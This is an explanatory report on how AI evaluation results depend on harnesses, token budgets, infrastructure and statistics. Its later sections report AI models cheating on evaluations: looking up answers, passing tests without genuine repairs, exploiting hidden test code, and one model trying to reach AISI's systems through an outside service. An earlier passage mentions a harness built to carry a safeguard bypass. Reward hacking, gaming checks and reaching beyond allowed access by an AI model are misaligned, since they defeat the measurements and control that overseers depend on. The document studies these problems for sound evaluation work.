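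The 99.9% is evidence that Astra, at its best, can solve nearly all of these games with context features that OpenAI sells to its customers. It does not show how far Astra is ahead of other models, because ARC Prize had tested those without the Provider Adapter. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, featured the 99.9%, and news reports compared it with Sol's 7.8% from the Standard harness. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage did this too. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

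Opus 5 may also do much better in another harness. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that score for Opus 5 in the team's own software. The claim comes from a vendor and is presumably based on the public games, since ARC Prize keeps the others secret, but it is a reason to doubt that a score of 99.9% sets Astra apart.

Tools also complicate comparisons between models and people. In a third harness, PRO-LONG, Astra could write and run code, and it built maze solvers and programs that tracked moving guards. The people in ARC Prize's human baseline had no such tools. ARC Prize therefore treats the PRO-LONG results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

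### A shared harness or a tailored one

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises testers to grade every model's output in the same way, but to decide how far to standardise prompts and settings according to what they want to learn. If two models share a harness, neither can score higher because it has better tools, but one may still have had more training with those tools. Developers train their models with particular tools and ways of handling memory, and testing a model without them can miss much of what it can do. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reports a 23-point difference on τ-bench between its own interface and the standard one, according to Epoch AI.

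A tailored harness produces a score closer to what a skilled user could achieve, but that score also depends on the skill of the engineers who built the harness. A developer may have spent months refining its harness, while an outside evaluator has days. Epoch AI also warns that customising a harness for each model may fit it to the test. OpenAI concedes that building the best possible harness for every task and system is impractical.

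Running each model in several harnesses, and reporting every result, avoids having to choose. In this invented example, companies A and B each have a model and a harness:

| | Harness A | Harness B |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 61% |
| Model B | 60% | 72% |

A tester who used only harness A would report that model A leads by 10 points, while one who used only harness B would report that model B leads by 11. The full table shows that the models' best scores are close and that each does better in its own developer's software. Testing both models in both harnesses requires twice as many trials as using one harness, but a tester who can't run that many should at least avoid announcing a winner.

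The tailored result matters more for deciding whether to release a model with dangerous abilities, because attackers can build harnesses too. When experts at the AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GPT-5.5's safeguards, they found a way to bypass them and used an AI coding agent to build a harness for the bypass. According to OpenAI, this harness inserted the bypass into each conversation and preserved it from one turn to the next. Testing only with requests typed by hand could not have shown that the safeguards resist an expert.

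### OpenAI's request to use Codex

OpenAI asks outside evaluators of its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline in Codex, its coding agent. It calls this a "common floor". Customers are likely to use the models through Codex, so a test in a stripped-down harness could miss capabilities that ordinary users can already access. As evidence, OpenAI cites its own simulated cyberattacks, in which GPT-5.5 did better when the harness used compaction.

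This lets the tested company shape the test. That is little cause for concern when the test measures dangerous abilities, because a stronger harness tends to raise a score that the company has reason to want low, and an evaluator who ignored the advice might underestimate the risk. The concern is greater when the test ranks coding models. OpenAI also suggests Codex as a shared harness for comparing different developers' coding agents, which would mean running its rivals' models in software that OpenAI built. That comparison would be fair only if the tester also ran all the models in the rivals' harnesses.

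A harness chosen as a minimum can also end up being the strongest one tested. An evaluator with four days might run Codex, get a respectable score and stop there. The command-line version of Codex is at least open source, so an evaluator can inspect it, modify it and freeze the version used.

### How far a larger budget raises the score

AISI's cyber ranges are simulated company networks that a model must attack in many steps. OpenAI reports that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance on them by up to 59%, and that performance was still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI doesn't say in its summary whether the gain is relative or absolute. One of the ranges, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, and AISI reports the average number that each model completes. A relative gain of 59% would take a model from 10 steps to about 16, while an absolute gain of 59 percentage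 points would take it to about 29. A relative gain seems more likely, because AISI counts steps rather than percentages. The high-budget averages can also be based on few runs. For three models in one set of range results, AISI averaged 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only five up to 100 million.

On shorter cyber tasks, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* found that each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of points. If $S_0$ is the score at a budget of $B_0$ tokens and $g$ is the gain per doubling, then over the range tested

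$$S(B) \approx S_0 + g\log_2\frac{B}{B_0}$$

AISI describes a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. The token budget doubles about 4.6 times over that range, so the success rate would rise by an average of about 5.4 percentage points per doubling. At that rate, the next 5.4 points would require another 50 million tokens per trial.

Longer tasks need more tokens, so a tight budget cuts off the longest ones first. No model that AISI tested finished "The Last Ones", which would take an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthens the leading models' 80% time horizon on cyber tasks (the length of task they complete 80% of the time) from about 2 hours to 14. Newer models gain more from extra tokens, so a larger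 budget also makes progress look faster. The trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at the higher budget.

AISI nevertheless keeps the 2.5-million limit for its main series of time horizons. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that the limit keeps results comparable over time, and that without it the newest models would solve too many tasks for AISI to calculate a horizon. It acknowledges that the limit understates what these models can do. The low limit is reasonable for tracking a trend, but a government deciding how to defend its networks needs the high-budget result.

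More tokens don't help on every task. On HealthBench, a set of healthcare tasks, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra tokens help most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code. A tester can find out whether they help by raising the budget in stages. If the score stops rising, the tester has probably found the limit for that harness. If it is still rising when the money runs out, the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

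Readers also need to know the actual cost of each run. ARC Prize's testing policy caps a semi-private run at $10,000, but every Astra run in the table above cost more.

### Cost per success

A low success rate can still matter if attempts are cheap. The cost per success is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. If a trial costs $c$ on average and succeeds with probability $p$, the expected cost is

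$$\frac{c}{p}$$

At $10 a trial and a 20% success rate, the average cost per success is $50, because ten trials would cost $100 and succeed twice on average. The $10 price is realistic, since AISI spent about that much on an average run with its 50-million-token limit.

The formula describes repeated attempts at one task, so it can mislead when a tester applies it to a whole set. Suppose a model always solves one task out of five and never solves the other four. Its success rate is 20% and its cost per success is again $50, but the task it can solve costs $10 and it won't solve the others at any budget. Testers should therefore calculate cost per success separately for each task where they have enough trials.

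The cost per success also depends on when the tester stops each trial. These invented figures follow the pattern that AISI found on difficult tasks:

| Average cost per trial | Success rate | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | 2% | $100 |
| $10 | 20% | $50 |
| $40 | 40% | $100 |

Almost every trial ends before the model can succeed if the budget per trial is very small, but if it is very large, much of the money goes on trials in which the model has already made a fatal mistake. The budget with the lowest cost per success is useful for a business that wants to automate the task. It isn't necessarily the right one for a test of dangerous abilities, because a well-funded attacker may gladly pay $100 for a success. Even with a 1% success rate at $10 a trial, a success costs only $1,000 on average, which many criminals could afford if failed attempts didn't alert the victim.

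### Computing resources, time limits and service failures

The computer on which an agent works can also affect its score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that the company's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks for agents, didn't match the official leaderboard, and that up to 6% of the tasks were failing because of faults in the test machines. Each task comes with a recommended amount of memory and processing power. Anthropic's system shut down a task's container as soon as it exceeded that amount, while the leaderboard's system let containers exceed it briefly.

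Anthropic then ran the same Claude model, with the same harness and tasks, under six resource limits. The strictest enforced the recommended amounts exactly, and the loosest had no cap:

| Resource limit | Infrastructure errors | Score compared with the strictest limit |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the recommended amount | 5.8% | – |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | Slightly higher, within chance variation |
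| No cap | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

A 6-point gap would occur by chance less than one time in a hundred. Up to three times the recommended amount, the extra resources mainly prevented crashes, and most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Beyond that, the score rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6, so fewer crashes can't explain all of the gain. The extra resources also let the model use methods that needed more memory. In one statistics task, some models begin by installing many software packages. Under a tight limit, the container runs out of memory before they write any code, but a model that does the mathematics with basic tools can still succeed.

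The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where scores on 227 tasks rose by 1.54 points with five times the usual memory. Anthropic saw an effect in the same direction across its own models but did not rigorously test other companies' models. It suggests being sceptical of leads of less than 3 points unless the tester has documented and matched the set-ups. It also recommends that each task specify two amounts of resources, one that is guaranteed and a higher one at which the system stops the container. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, it found that a ceiling of three times the guaranteed amount removed most of the crashes without making the tasks noticeably easier.

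A time limit makes results depend partly on the speed of the service. If a trial is limited to an hour and the developer's servers are busy, the model completes fewer steps. Anthropic noticed that pass rates seemed to vary with the time of day, though it hasn't measured this formally. A developer can reserve machines for its tests, but an outside tester usually shares machines with paying customers. Running the test at several times of day and on several days helps average out these differences, as well as the random variation between trials.

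Service failures can look like wrong answers. Epoch AI ran open models through several companies that host them, on a set of 198 difficult science questions. Some hosts rejected requests when they received too many, and others cut answers short. One host never received the reasoning setting, so the model performed the same at all three levels. Hosts had more trouble with a newer model than with established ones, which is a problem for evaluators who want to test models as soon as they come out. If 5% of trials fail this way and the tester counts them as wrong, a model that should score 64% gets 60.8%. Epoch AI counted failures as wrong here to expose the hosts' faults, but for its own published scores it normally repeats the trials until the errors are gone.

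The International Network advises evaluators to detect a badly running model by comparing early results with the developer's published scores and investigating any large difference. On a test of dangerous abilities, however, matching low scores prove little, because the developer may have used an equally weak harness.

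## Repeating runs and stating uncertainty

Even with the harness and budget fixed, a second run of the same evaluation usually gives a slightly different score. How much averaging many trials helps depends on whether testers want to know how well the model performs on the tasks in the set or on similar tasks.

### These tasks or others like them

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), guidance written for the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes "benchmark accuracy" from "generalized accuracy". Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on a fixed set of questions, while generalized accuracy is its performance on all the similar questions the set might have included.

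Suppose a model takes 500 coding tasks. It always solves 360 of them, never solves 60, and solves each of the other 80 half the time, so its average score is 80%. In one run, it might by luck solve 45 of those 80 and score 81%. The score also depends on luck in the choice of tasks, because another 500 of the same kind might include only 340 that the model always solves. Repeating the run averages out the first kind of luck but not the second.

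A standard error measures how far chance typically moves a score from its true value. A range of about two standard errors on either side, known as a 95% confidence interval, should include the true value about 95% of the time. With $K$ trials of each of $n$ tasks,

$$SE_{\text{these tasks}} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_W^2/K}{n}} \qquad SE_{\text{other tasks}} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_B^2+\sigma_W^2/K}{n}}$$

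The within-task variance, $\sigma_W^2$, measures how much results differ between repeated trials of the same task. It is $p(1-p)$ for a task that the model solves with probability $p$, which gives 0.25 for each of the 80 uncertain tasks, zero for the rest, and an average of 0.04 over all 500. The between-task variance, $\sigma_B^2$, measures how much the model's probability of success differs from task to task, and is 0.12 here.

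| Trials per task | Standard error for these exact tasks | Standard error for other tasks like them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 points | 1.8 points |
| 5 | 0.4 points | 1.6 points |
| 25 | 0.2 points | 1.6 points |

Even unlimited trials would leave an error of 1.5 points in estimating performance on other tasks. The tester would need 2,000 tasks to halve the original error of 1.8 points.

Repeat runs of a fixed task set are most useful for claims about that set, such as whether a new harness improves the score or whether an outsider's re-run matches the developer's figure. Anthropic's average of 25 trials on SWE-bench Verified, for example, is a very precise measure of performance on that benchmark, but the repetition adds little support for a claim that the model can repair software in general.

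The formula for other tasks also assumes that the tester drew the tasks at random from a larger supply. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, the Anthropic paper that set out this approach for language models, Miller (2024) asks readers to imagine an infinite, unseen population of questions. In practice, designers choose their tasks instead of sampling them. Writing for METR (2026), one of the time-horizon method's lead authors explains that most benchmark developers, including METR, mainly build tasks that models can't yet do but might manage in a year or two. The error estimate therefore applies to other tasks chosen in the same way, which may not resemble ordinary work.

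### How many trials to run

A tester who runs each task only once can't separate the two variances, because the results show only their total, 0.16. The usual formula, which divides the standard deviation of the results by $\sqrt{n}$, gives 1.8 points. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the guidance, this is a valid standard error for generalized accuracy but overstates the uncertainty about a fixed benchmark.

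Testers can also make the mistake of treating 25 trials of 500 tasks as 12,500 independent results, which gives a standard error of 0.4 points. That is twice the correct figure for these exact tasks and about a quarter of the correct figure for other tasks. It would be right only if they had run 12,500 different tasks once each.

Miller advises adding trials until the within-task variance divided by $K$ is much smaller than the between-task variance. In the example above, a few trials are enough. Repeating is more useful if a model's chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 100% across tasks, because the within-task variance is then twice the between-task variance. In that case, running four trials per task instead of one halves the variance of the score, but no number of trials can cut it by more than two-thirds.

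NIST analysed 22 AI models that averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on a test of logical arguments. The models answered each table problem more consistently across repeated trials, so extra trials would help more on the logic test. NIST used a statistical model that estimates the AI models' abilities and the questions' difficulties together. This method can give narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averaging, but it requires more assumptions about the data.

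Miller advises against trying to save money by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses its words. At the lowest temperature, the 80 uncertain tasks might turn into 40 certain passes and 40 certain failures. Repeat runs would then agree perfectly, but the standard error for other tasks would stay at 1.8 points however many runs the tester did. Lowering the temperature can also change the expected score, which rises from 67% to 75% in one of Miller's examples.

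More trials can't correct an error that affects every trial in the same way. A grader that accepts 10% of bad answers will still do so on the twenty-fifth run. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends that testers vary choices such as the temperature and scoring method, or report both the score and how much it depends on them.

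### Comparing two models on the same tasks

If two models attempt the same tasks, their scores tend to rise and fall together, because a hard task is usually hard for both. The tester should therefore calculate the difference in score on each task and find the standard error of those differences. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026), which tests whether optimising a model has made it less accurate, compares this method to measuring the same patients before and after a treatment.

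For two models with $K$ trials each, the standard error of the difference on other tasks is

$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{\frac{\omega^2+(\sigma_{W,A}^2+\sigma_{W,B}^2)/K}{n}}$$

where $\omega^2$ is the variance, from task to task, of the gap between the models' chances of success. Suppose both models have the variances in the coding example, and their success rates across tasks have a correlation of 0.5. With one trial per task, pairing reduces the standard error from 2.5 points to 2.0. With 25 trials, it reduces it from 2.2 to 1.6.

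Suppose model A scores 81% and model B 80% after 25 trials per task. When comparing them on these exact tasks, the standard error is about 0.25 points. The lead is four times that, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. When generalizing to other tasks, the standard error is larger than the lead, so model B could easily be better. NIST warns that models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy.

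Using paired tests, METR found that two models, including o3, did better in Vivaria, its old testing software, than in Inspect. It estimated o3's time horizon at 94 minutes in Vivaria (interval 49 to 171) and 78 minutes in Inspect (interval 39 to 150). Those intervals overlap almost completely, so the difference was clear only when METR compared the results task by task. Most of the width of each interval came from the choice of tasks, which was the same in both systems.

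Testers can also calculate in advance how many tasks they need. To detect a true difference of $\delta$ four times out of five, while raising a false alarm in only 5% of comparisons between equal models, the number is

$$n = 7.85 \times \frac{\omega^2+(\sigma_{W,A}^2+\sigma_{W,B}^2)/K}{\delta^2}$$

In the coding example, detecting a 3-point difference takes about 1,740 tasks with one trial each, or about 1,070 with 25 trials each, so 500 tasks aren't enough in either case. Miller recommends at least 1,000 questions for a new evaluation, based on an example that gives 969. He mistakenly uses a variance of 1/9 in that example, but his assumptions give 1/12, which lowers the answer to about 730. The example also leaves out variation between trials, which would raise the number, so 1,000 is still a sensible minimum.

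### Tasks that belong together

These formulas treat every task as a separate piece of evidence. Ten repairs to the same open-source program provide less evidence than repairs to ten different programs, because a model that knows the program well will probably do well on all ten. Miller calculated standard errors with and without an adjustment for such groups, using results from Anthropic's models:

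| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Error ignoring the groups | Error allowing for them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 points | 1.34 points |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 points | 0.51 points |
| MGSM (mathematics in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 points | 1.62 points |

Each group in the reading tests, DROP and RACE-H, is a set of questions about one passage, while each group in MGSM is the same question in ten languages. Adjusting for these groups triples the standard error for DROP but barely changes it for RACE-H.

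If every group contains $m$ tasks, and results within a group have a correlation of $\rho$, the standard error grows by a factor of

$$\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

If the 500 coding tasks came from 50 programs with ten tasks each, and the correlation were 0.2, the error for one trial per task would rise from 1.8 points to 3.0. The set would be only as informative as about 180 unrelated tasks.

Miller applies both corrections to two invented models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Dreadnought scores higher on two of the three tests, but once he pairs the results and allows for the groups, only Galleon's lead on the third is too large to put down to chance.

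### One success, average success and success every time

An average of 80% doesn't show whether the model solves the same tasks every time. Testers therefore sometimes report the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts, often written pass@k, or the share that it solves in all $k$, often written pass^k. For the 500 coding tasks and five attempts, the expected results are:

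| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Success in all five attempts | 72.5% |
| Average success | 80% |
| Success in at least one of five attempts | 87.5% |

An average success rate doesn't determine how many tasks a model solves every time or at least once. If a model had an 80% chance on every task, then over five runs it would solve about 33% of the tasks every time and nearly 100% at least once. METR reports that on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. It therefore solved about two-thirds of the tasks at least once, but one-third every time.

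Success in at least one attempt is the more useful measure when someone can easily recognise a good result, such as a repair that a script can check. It also suits many tests of dangerous abilities, because an attacker may be able to keep trying. Success in every attempt matters when a failure has serious consequences or is hard to spot. The METR author notes that some tasks are worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) treats consistency as one part of reliability, along with predictability and robustness.

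A tester who has run more than $k$ trials can use all of them to estimate the result of $k$ attempts. Suppose the model repaired the calendar program in three trials out of five. Of the ten possible pairs of trials, nine include at least one success and three consist of two successes. The estimates for two attempts are therefore 90% for at least one success and 30% for two. The report needs to state $k$ for either measure, because a company that reports its best result out of five attempts can look better than an equally capable rival that reports an average.

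### Reporting only the best result

A developer can also take advantage of chance by testing several versions of a model and publishing only the highest score. If $m$ versions are equally good and chance affects each score independently, the best score will on average exceed the true value by:

| Versions tested | Expected excess |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 standard errors |
| 10 | 1.5 standard errors |
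| 27 | 2.0 standard errors |
| 50 | 2.2 standard errors |

If a developer ran 27 identical copies of the 80% model once each on the 500 tasks, it could expect the best copy to score about 81.8%. The usual interval around that score would be misleading because it doesn't account for choosing the best of 27 runs. On a test of dangerous abilities, the developer could instead publish the lowest score.

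The remedy is to test the chosen version again and report only the new result. Fresh trials on the same tasks remove the effect of luck in the first trials. But if the versions differ in which tasks they can solve, the chosen version may also have scored best because the tasks happened to suit it, and only new tasks can correct for that.

### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined this kind of selection on Chatbot Arena, a public website where users see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores, and a model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of their direct contests. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

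They sampled these contests from January to March 2025 and identified anonymous models that developers were testing before release. Meta had 27 of these models on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google had ten. Developers could test several versions in private and didn't have to publish the scores. The researchers found no private models from academic laboratories.

Researchers secretly submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model for ranking. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

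LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* argues that the 17-point gap between identical copies was ordinary noise because their confidence intervals overlapped. That is true, but a developer that publishes only its best score benefits from this noise. Each copy's interval extended about 21 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 11. With that standard error, the best of 27 identical copies would gain about 22 points by chance.

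LMArena estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. This is compatible with the larger figure, because more votes make each score more precise. LMArena also rightly objected that the researchers had chosen how much the models varied in a simulation where private testing raised scores by 100 points or more. The paper gives a gain of about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another.

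The operators added that fresh votes after release remove the bias, and that helping developers find their best model is a good thing. Fresh votes do remove the benefit of luck, but a developer that can try 27 versions still has a better chance of finding one that Arena's users like. LMArena said any developer could do the same under a policy it had published in March 2024. But it also promised to state explicitly that developers may test several versions, which suggests the policy had not made this clear.

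Singh and colleagues also objected that Google and OpenAI had each received, by their estimate, about a fifth of all Arena data. When they trained a model on a mixture containing 70% Arena data, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that this result doesn't show what would happen with human voters, because ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and a language model as judge.

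The site has since adopted some of the researchers' recommendations. By September 2025, LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* required a public list of retired models. It also required scores based on pre-release votes to be labeled "preliminary" until enough new votes had come in. The policy doesn't set a number, although LMArena had mentioned 2,000 in its reply.

Arena made another change after a dispute over Llama 4. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), its operators said Meta should have made clear that its entry was customised to appeal to human voters. Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, requires a developer that gives the public early access to a model through the site to confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release.

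Singh and colleagues mainly recommended that every score be published permanently and that developers test only a few versions at once, perhaps three. Arena has not adopted either recommendation. *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a later version of its policy, still lets developers test several versions anonymously, receive the results in private and withdraw a model before its test is complete. Readers therefore can't tell how many versions a developer tried.

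More votes can also introduce new errors. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in May 2026 the site began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into contests, which narrowed the confidence intervals. But these voters favoured the answer on the left, and models from the same developer as the model used earlier in the chat had an advantage. Arena estimated and corrected for both biases. Without the correction, the narrower intervals would have made the scores look more reliable than they were.

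### Why few long tasks give wide intervals

A large task set can still give an imprecise result if few of its tasks are near the limit of the model's ability. METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* gives the 95% interval as 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 31 of METR's 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and the shorter ones do little to narrow the estimate once a model solves nearly all of them.

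Suppose a model's success rate falls by 10 points each time the length of the task doubles, and the tester has 30 tasks close to the model's horizon. The standard error of the success rate on those tasks is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{30}} \approx 9 \text{ points}$$

An error of 9 points moves the estimated horizon by nine-tenths of a doubling, or a factor of almost two, and an error twice as large moves it by a factor of about 3.5. With so few tasks, one or two extra successes can noticeably raise the estimate, as *How to game the METR plot* observed about METR's earlier set. A decision about whether a run involved cheating can have the same effect.

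METR calculates its intervals by bootstrapping. It draws a new sample from its groups of tasks, individual tasks and runs, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and then fits the curve again. It repeats this many times, and the middle 95% of the estimates form the interval. The interval therefore describes how much the result might change with different tasks. METR notes that the interval exaggerates the variation between runs, so someone who re-ran the same tasks should expect a much closer match.

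Adding long tasks narrows the interval. When METR added them for version 1.1 of its task set, the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. The METR author still sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the last one, although comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than their separate intervals suggest. The long-term trend is easier to measure because time horizons had grown about sixfold in nine months, far more than the usual error of about a factor of two in either direction.

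High reliability is harder still to measure. The METR author estimates that a 99% time horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths. A model that fails 1% of tasks would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 300. The share of faulty tasks would also have to be far below 1%. If 2% were impossible to pass, no model could score above 98%, and METR would have to put every model's 99% horizon at zero.

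## Reading transcripts for cheating, refusals and underperformance

The statistics for repeated runs count each trial only as a pass or a failure. But a model that passes the calendar task may have downloaded a later version of the code that someone else had already fixed, and a model that fails may have refused to try or failed on purpose. Reviewers read the transcripts to find such cases.

### From flagged transcripts to a corrected score

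METR runs each task six times, which produces about 1,000 transcripts for each model. It uses language models, keyword searches and some reading by hand to look for signs of cheating. Several people then check the flagged runs and decide whether to change the scores.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within NIST, also uses language models to review transcripts. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends starting with reviewers that flag too much, because people can dismiss a false alarm but may never look at a case the reviewers missed. CAISI's reviewers became more reliable once they were given the intended solution, the result of the trial and examples of what to flag and what to ignore. CAISI has several models review each transcript because any one model makes occasional errors.

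People should also read a random sample of the unflagged transcripts. Suppose a model passes 640 of 1,000 trials, the automatic reviewers flag 100 of those passes, and people confirm cheating in 60. They then read a random 60 of the 540 unflagged passes and find one more case. This suggests that the reviewers missed about nine cases, although with such a small sample the true number could be nearly 50. People should read some of the failures too, because a refusal, a crash or a faulty grader can make a capable model look weak.

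Testers should write down what counts as cheating before they see the scores, and tell the model what it may not do. CAISI found that it had never told models not to look up answers online for Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag exercises. On CVE-Bench, where models attack programs with known flaws, it had forbidden them to look up "any additional information" about the flaw, although it considered downloading the program's source code reasonable. Clearer rules also reduced the reviewers' false alarms.

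The tester can then count a disqualified trial as a failure or drop it. CAISI suggests dropping such trials if cheating is rare and, if it is common, adding an automatic check to the grader that fails them. With 60 passes disqualified, the 64% score falls to 58% if they count as failures and to 61.7% if the tester drops them. Reporting all three scores shows readers how much the result depends on the reviewers' judgement.

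### How often models cheat

In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman searched CAISI's past transcripts for trials in which a model exploited a gap between what a task was meant to measure and how it worked in practice. A trial could count even if the model broke no stated rule. CAISI's *Background* explains that the evaluator's intent, not the model's, matters for measurement. An innocent misunderstanding inflates a score as much as a deliberate trick does, and both put models that follow the instructions at a disadvantage.

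| Benchmark | What the models did | Share of transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Found published answers online | At least 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up a newer version of the code | At least 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Passed the tests without a genuine repair | At least 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's internal version) | Crashed the target without using the specified flaw | At least 4.8% |

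CAISI had people confirm every case, but the automatic reviewers may have missed others. The low averages can also hide a larger effect on one model. Of the five models tested on SWE-bench Verified, only OpenAI's o4-mini passed tests without genuinely fixing the code. It did so on five of 498 tasks, which raised its score by one percentage point. On CVE-Bench, several models cheated on the same few tasks, which suggests that those tasks needed fixing.

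Unsuccessful attempts were much more common. For example, every model guessed at the answer to at least one Cybench task, and no guess worked.

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts attempts to cheat, whether or not they succeeded. Every model examined sometimes tried to cheat on AISI's cybersecurity tasks. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that there were five models and that GPT-5.4's rate of attempted cheating was 14.1%. On one task, which was impossible because AISI had set it up wrongly, the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage.

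AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more. CAISI cites research by Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic in which more capable models generally cheated more. Those researchers had deliberately made the tasks impossible to pass honestly, so greater skill could help a model pass only by finding a way around the rules.

### METR's estimates for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol

Cheating can change a time horizon estimate far more than you would expect from CAISI's percentages. OpenAI reports that METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, where the model got credit from the grader without doing the intended task. After METR corrected for these, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

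With GPT-5.6 Sol, METR could not settle on a figure at all. It detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In some trials, Sol obtained information about hidden tests, and in another it found hidden code that gave away the expected answer. METR calculated the 50% time horizon under three rules:

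| Treatment of trials with cheating | Estimate | 95% interval | Question it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | How long are the tasks that the model completes by permitted means? |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | How well does the model do when it doesn't cheat? |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | – | How long are the tasks that the model gets past the grader by any means? |

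An invented example shows why the estimates can differ so much. A model attempts ten 16-hour tasks. It passes three honestly, fails three honestly and passes four by cheating. Its success rate is 30% if the tester counts cheating as failure, 50% if the tester discards the attempts that involved cheating, and 70% if the tester counts cheating as success. If the success rate falls by 10 points each time task length doubles, the 50% horizon is 4, 16 or 64 hours, respectively.

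METR's standard method is to count cheating as failure. This suits someone who wants to know how much usable work the model did, because code that passes the tests without doing the task is no use to a customer. But a model that cheated might have been able to do the task honestly, so this method can underestimate its ability.

Discarding the cheating trials avoids that assumption but requires assuming that the remaining trials are typical. They won't be if the model mostly cheats when it is stuck, because the tester would then be discarding trials that would otherwise have failed. For Sol, discarding also left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. The resulting interval extends up to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work.

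If evaluators count cheating as success, the score measures how good the model is at passing the test by any means. Finding a loophole can take skill, but a model that passes by finding an answer left in the test environment won't have that answer when it does ordinary work.

METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. Two are far above 16 hours, the point at which METR's task set stops being reliable. The third, 11.3 hours, depends on how much of the cheating METR caught and on its decision to treat every case as a failure. METR also thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a different prompt might have produced a different estimate. A tester could get better evidence by closing the loopholes and running the affected tasks again.

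METR still concluded that Sol was not significantly ahead of the best existing models at software and research tasks. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, so its independent test relied partly on the developer's own results.

### Refusals

A model that refuses a dangerous task usually scores zero, just like a model that can't do it. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* includes a test of whether a model could help someone get past the screening of DNA orders. The version of Sol that OpenAI planned to release refused outright. A "railfree" version, without the outside filters or trained refusals, set a new record. A tester with access only to the release version would have learned nothing about the model's ability at this task.

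A tester that has access only to a model that refuses can report two scores, one counting refusals as wrong and one covering only the answered questions. SecureBio did this in some of its tests of an early version of GPT-5.5. The two scores can rank models differently. On a test of rare expert knowledge, GPT-5.4 scored 57.2% on the questions it answered, compared with 53.2% for GPT-5.5. But GPT-5.4 refused about 16% of the questions, and GPT-5.5 refused only 4.9%. If every refusal were counted as wrong, GPT-5.4 would score about 48% and GPT-5.5 above 50%.

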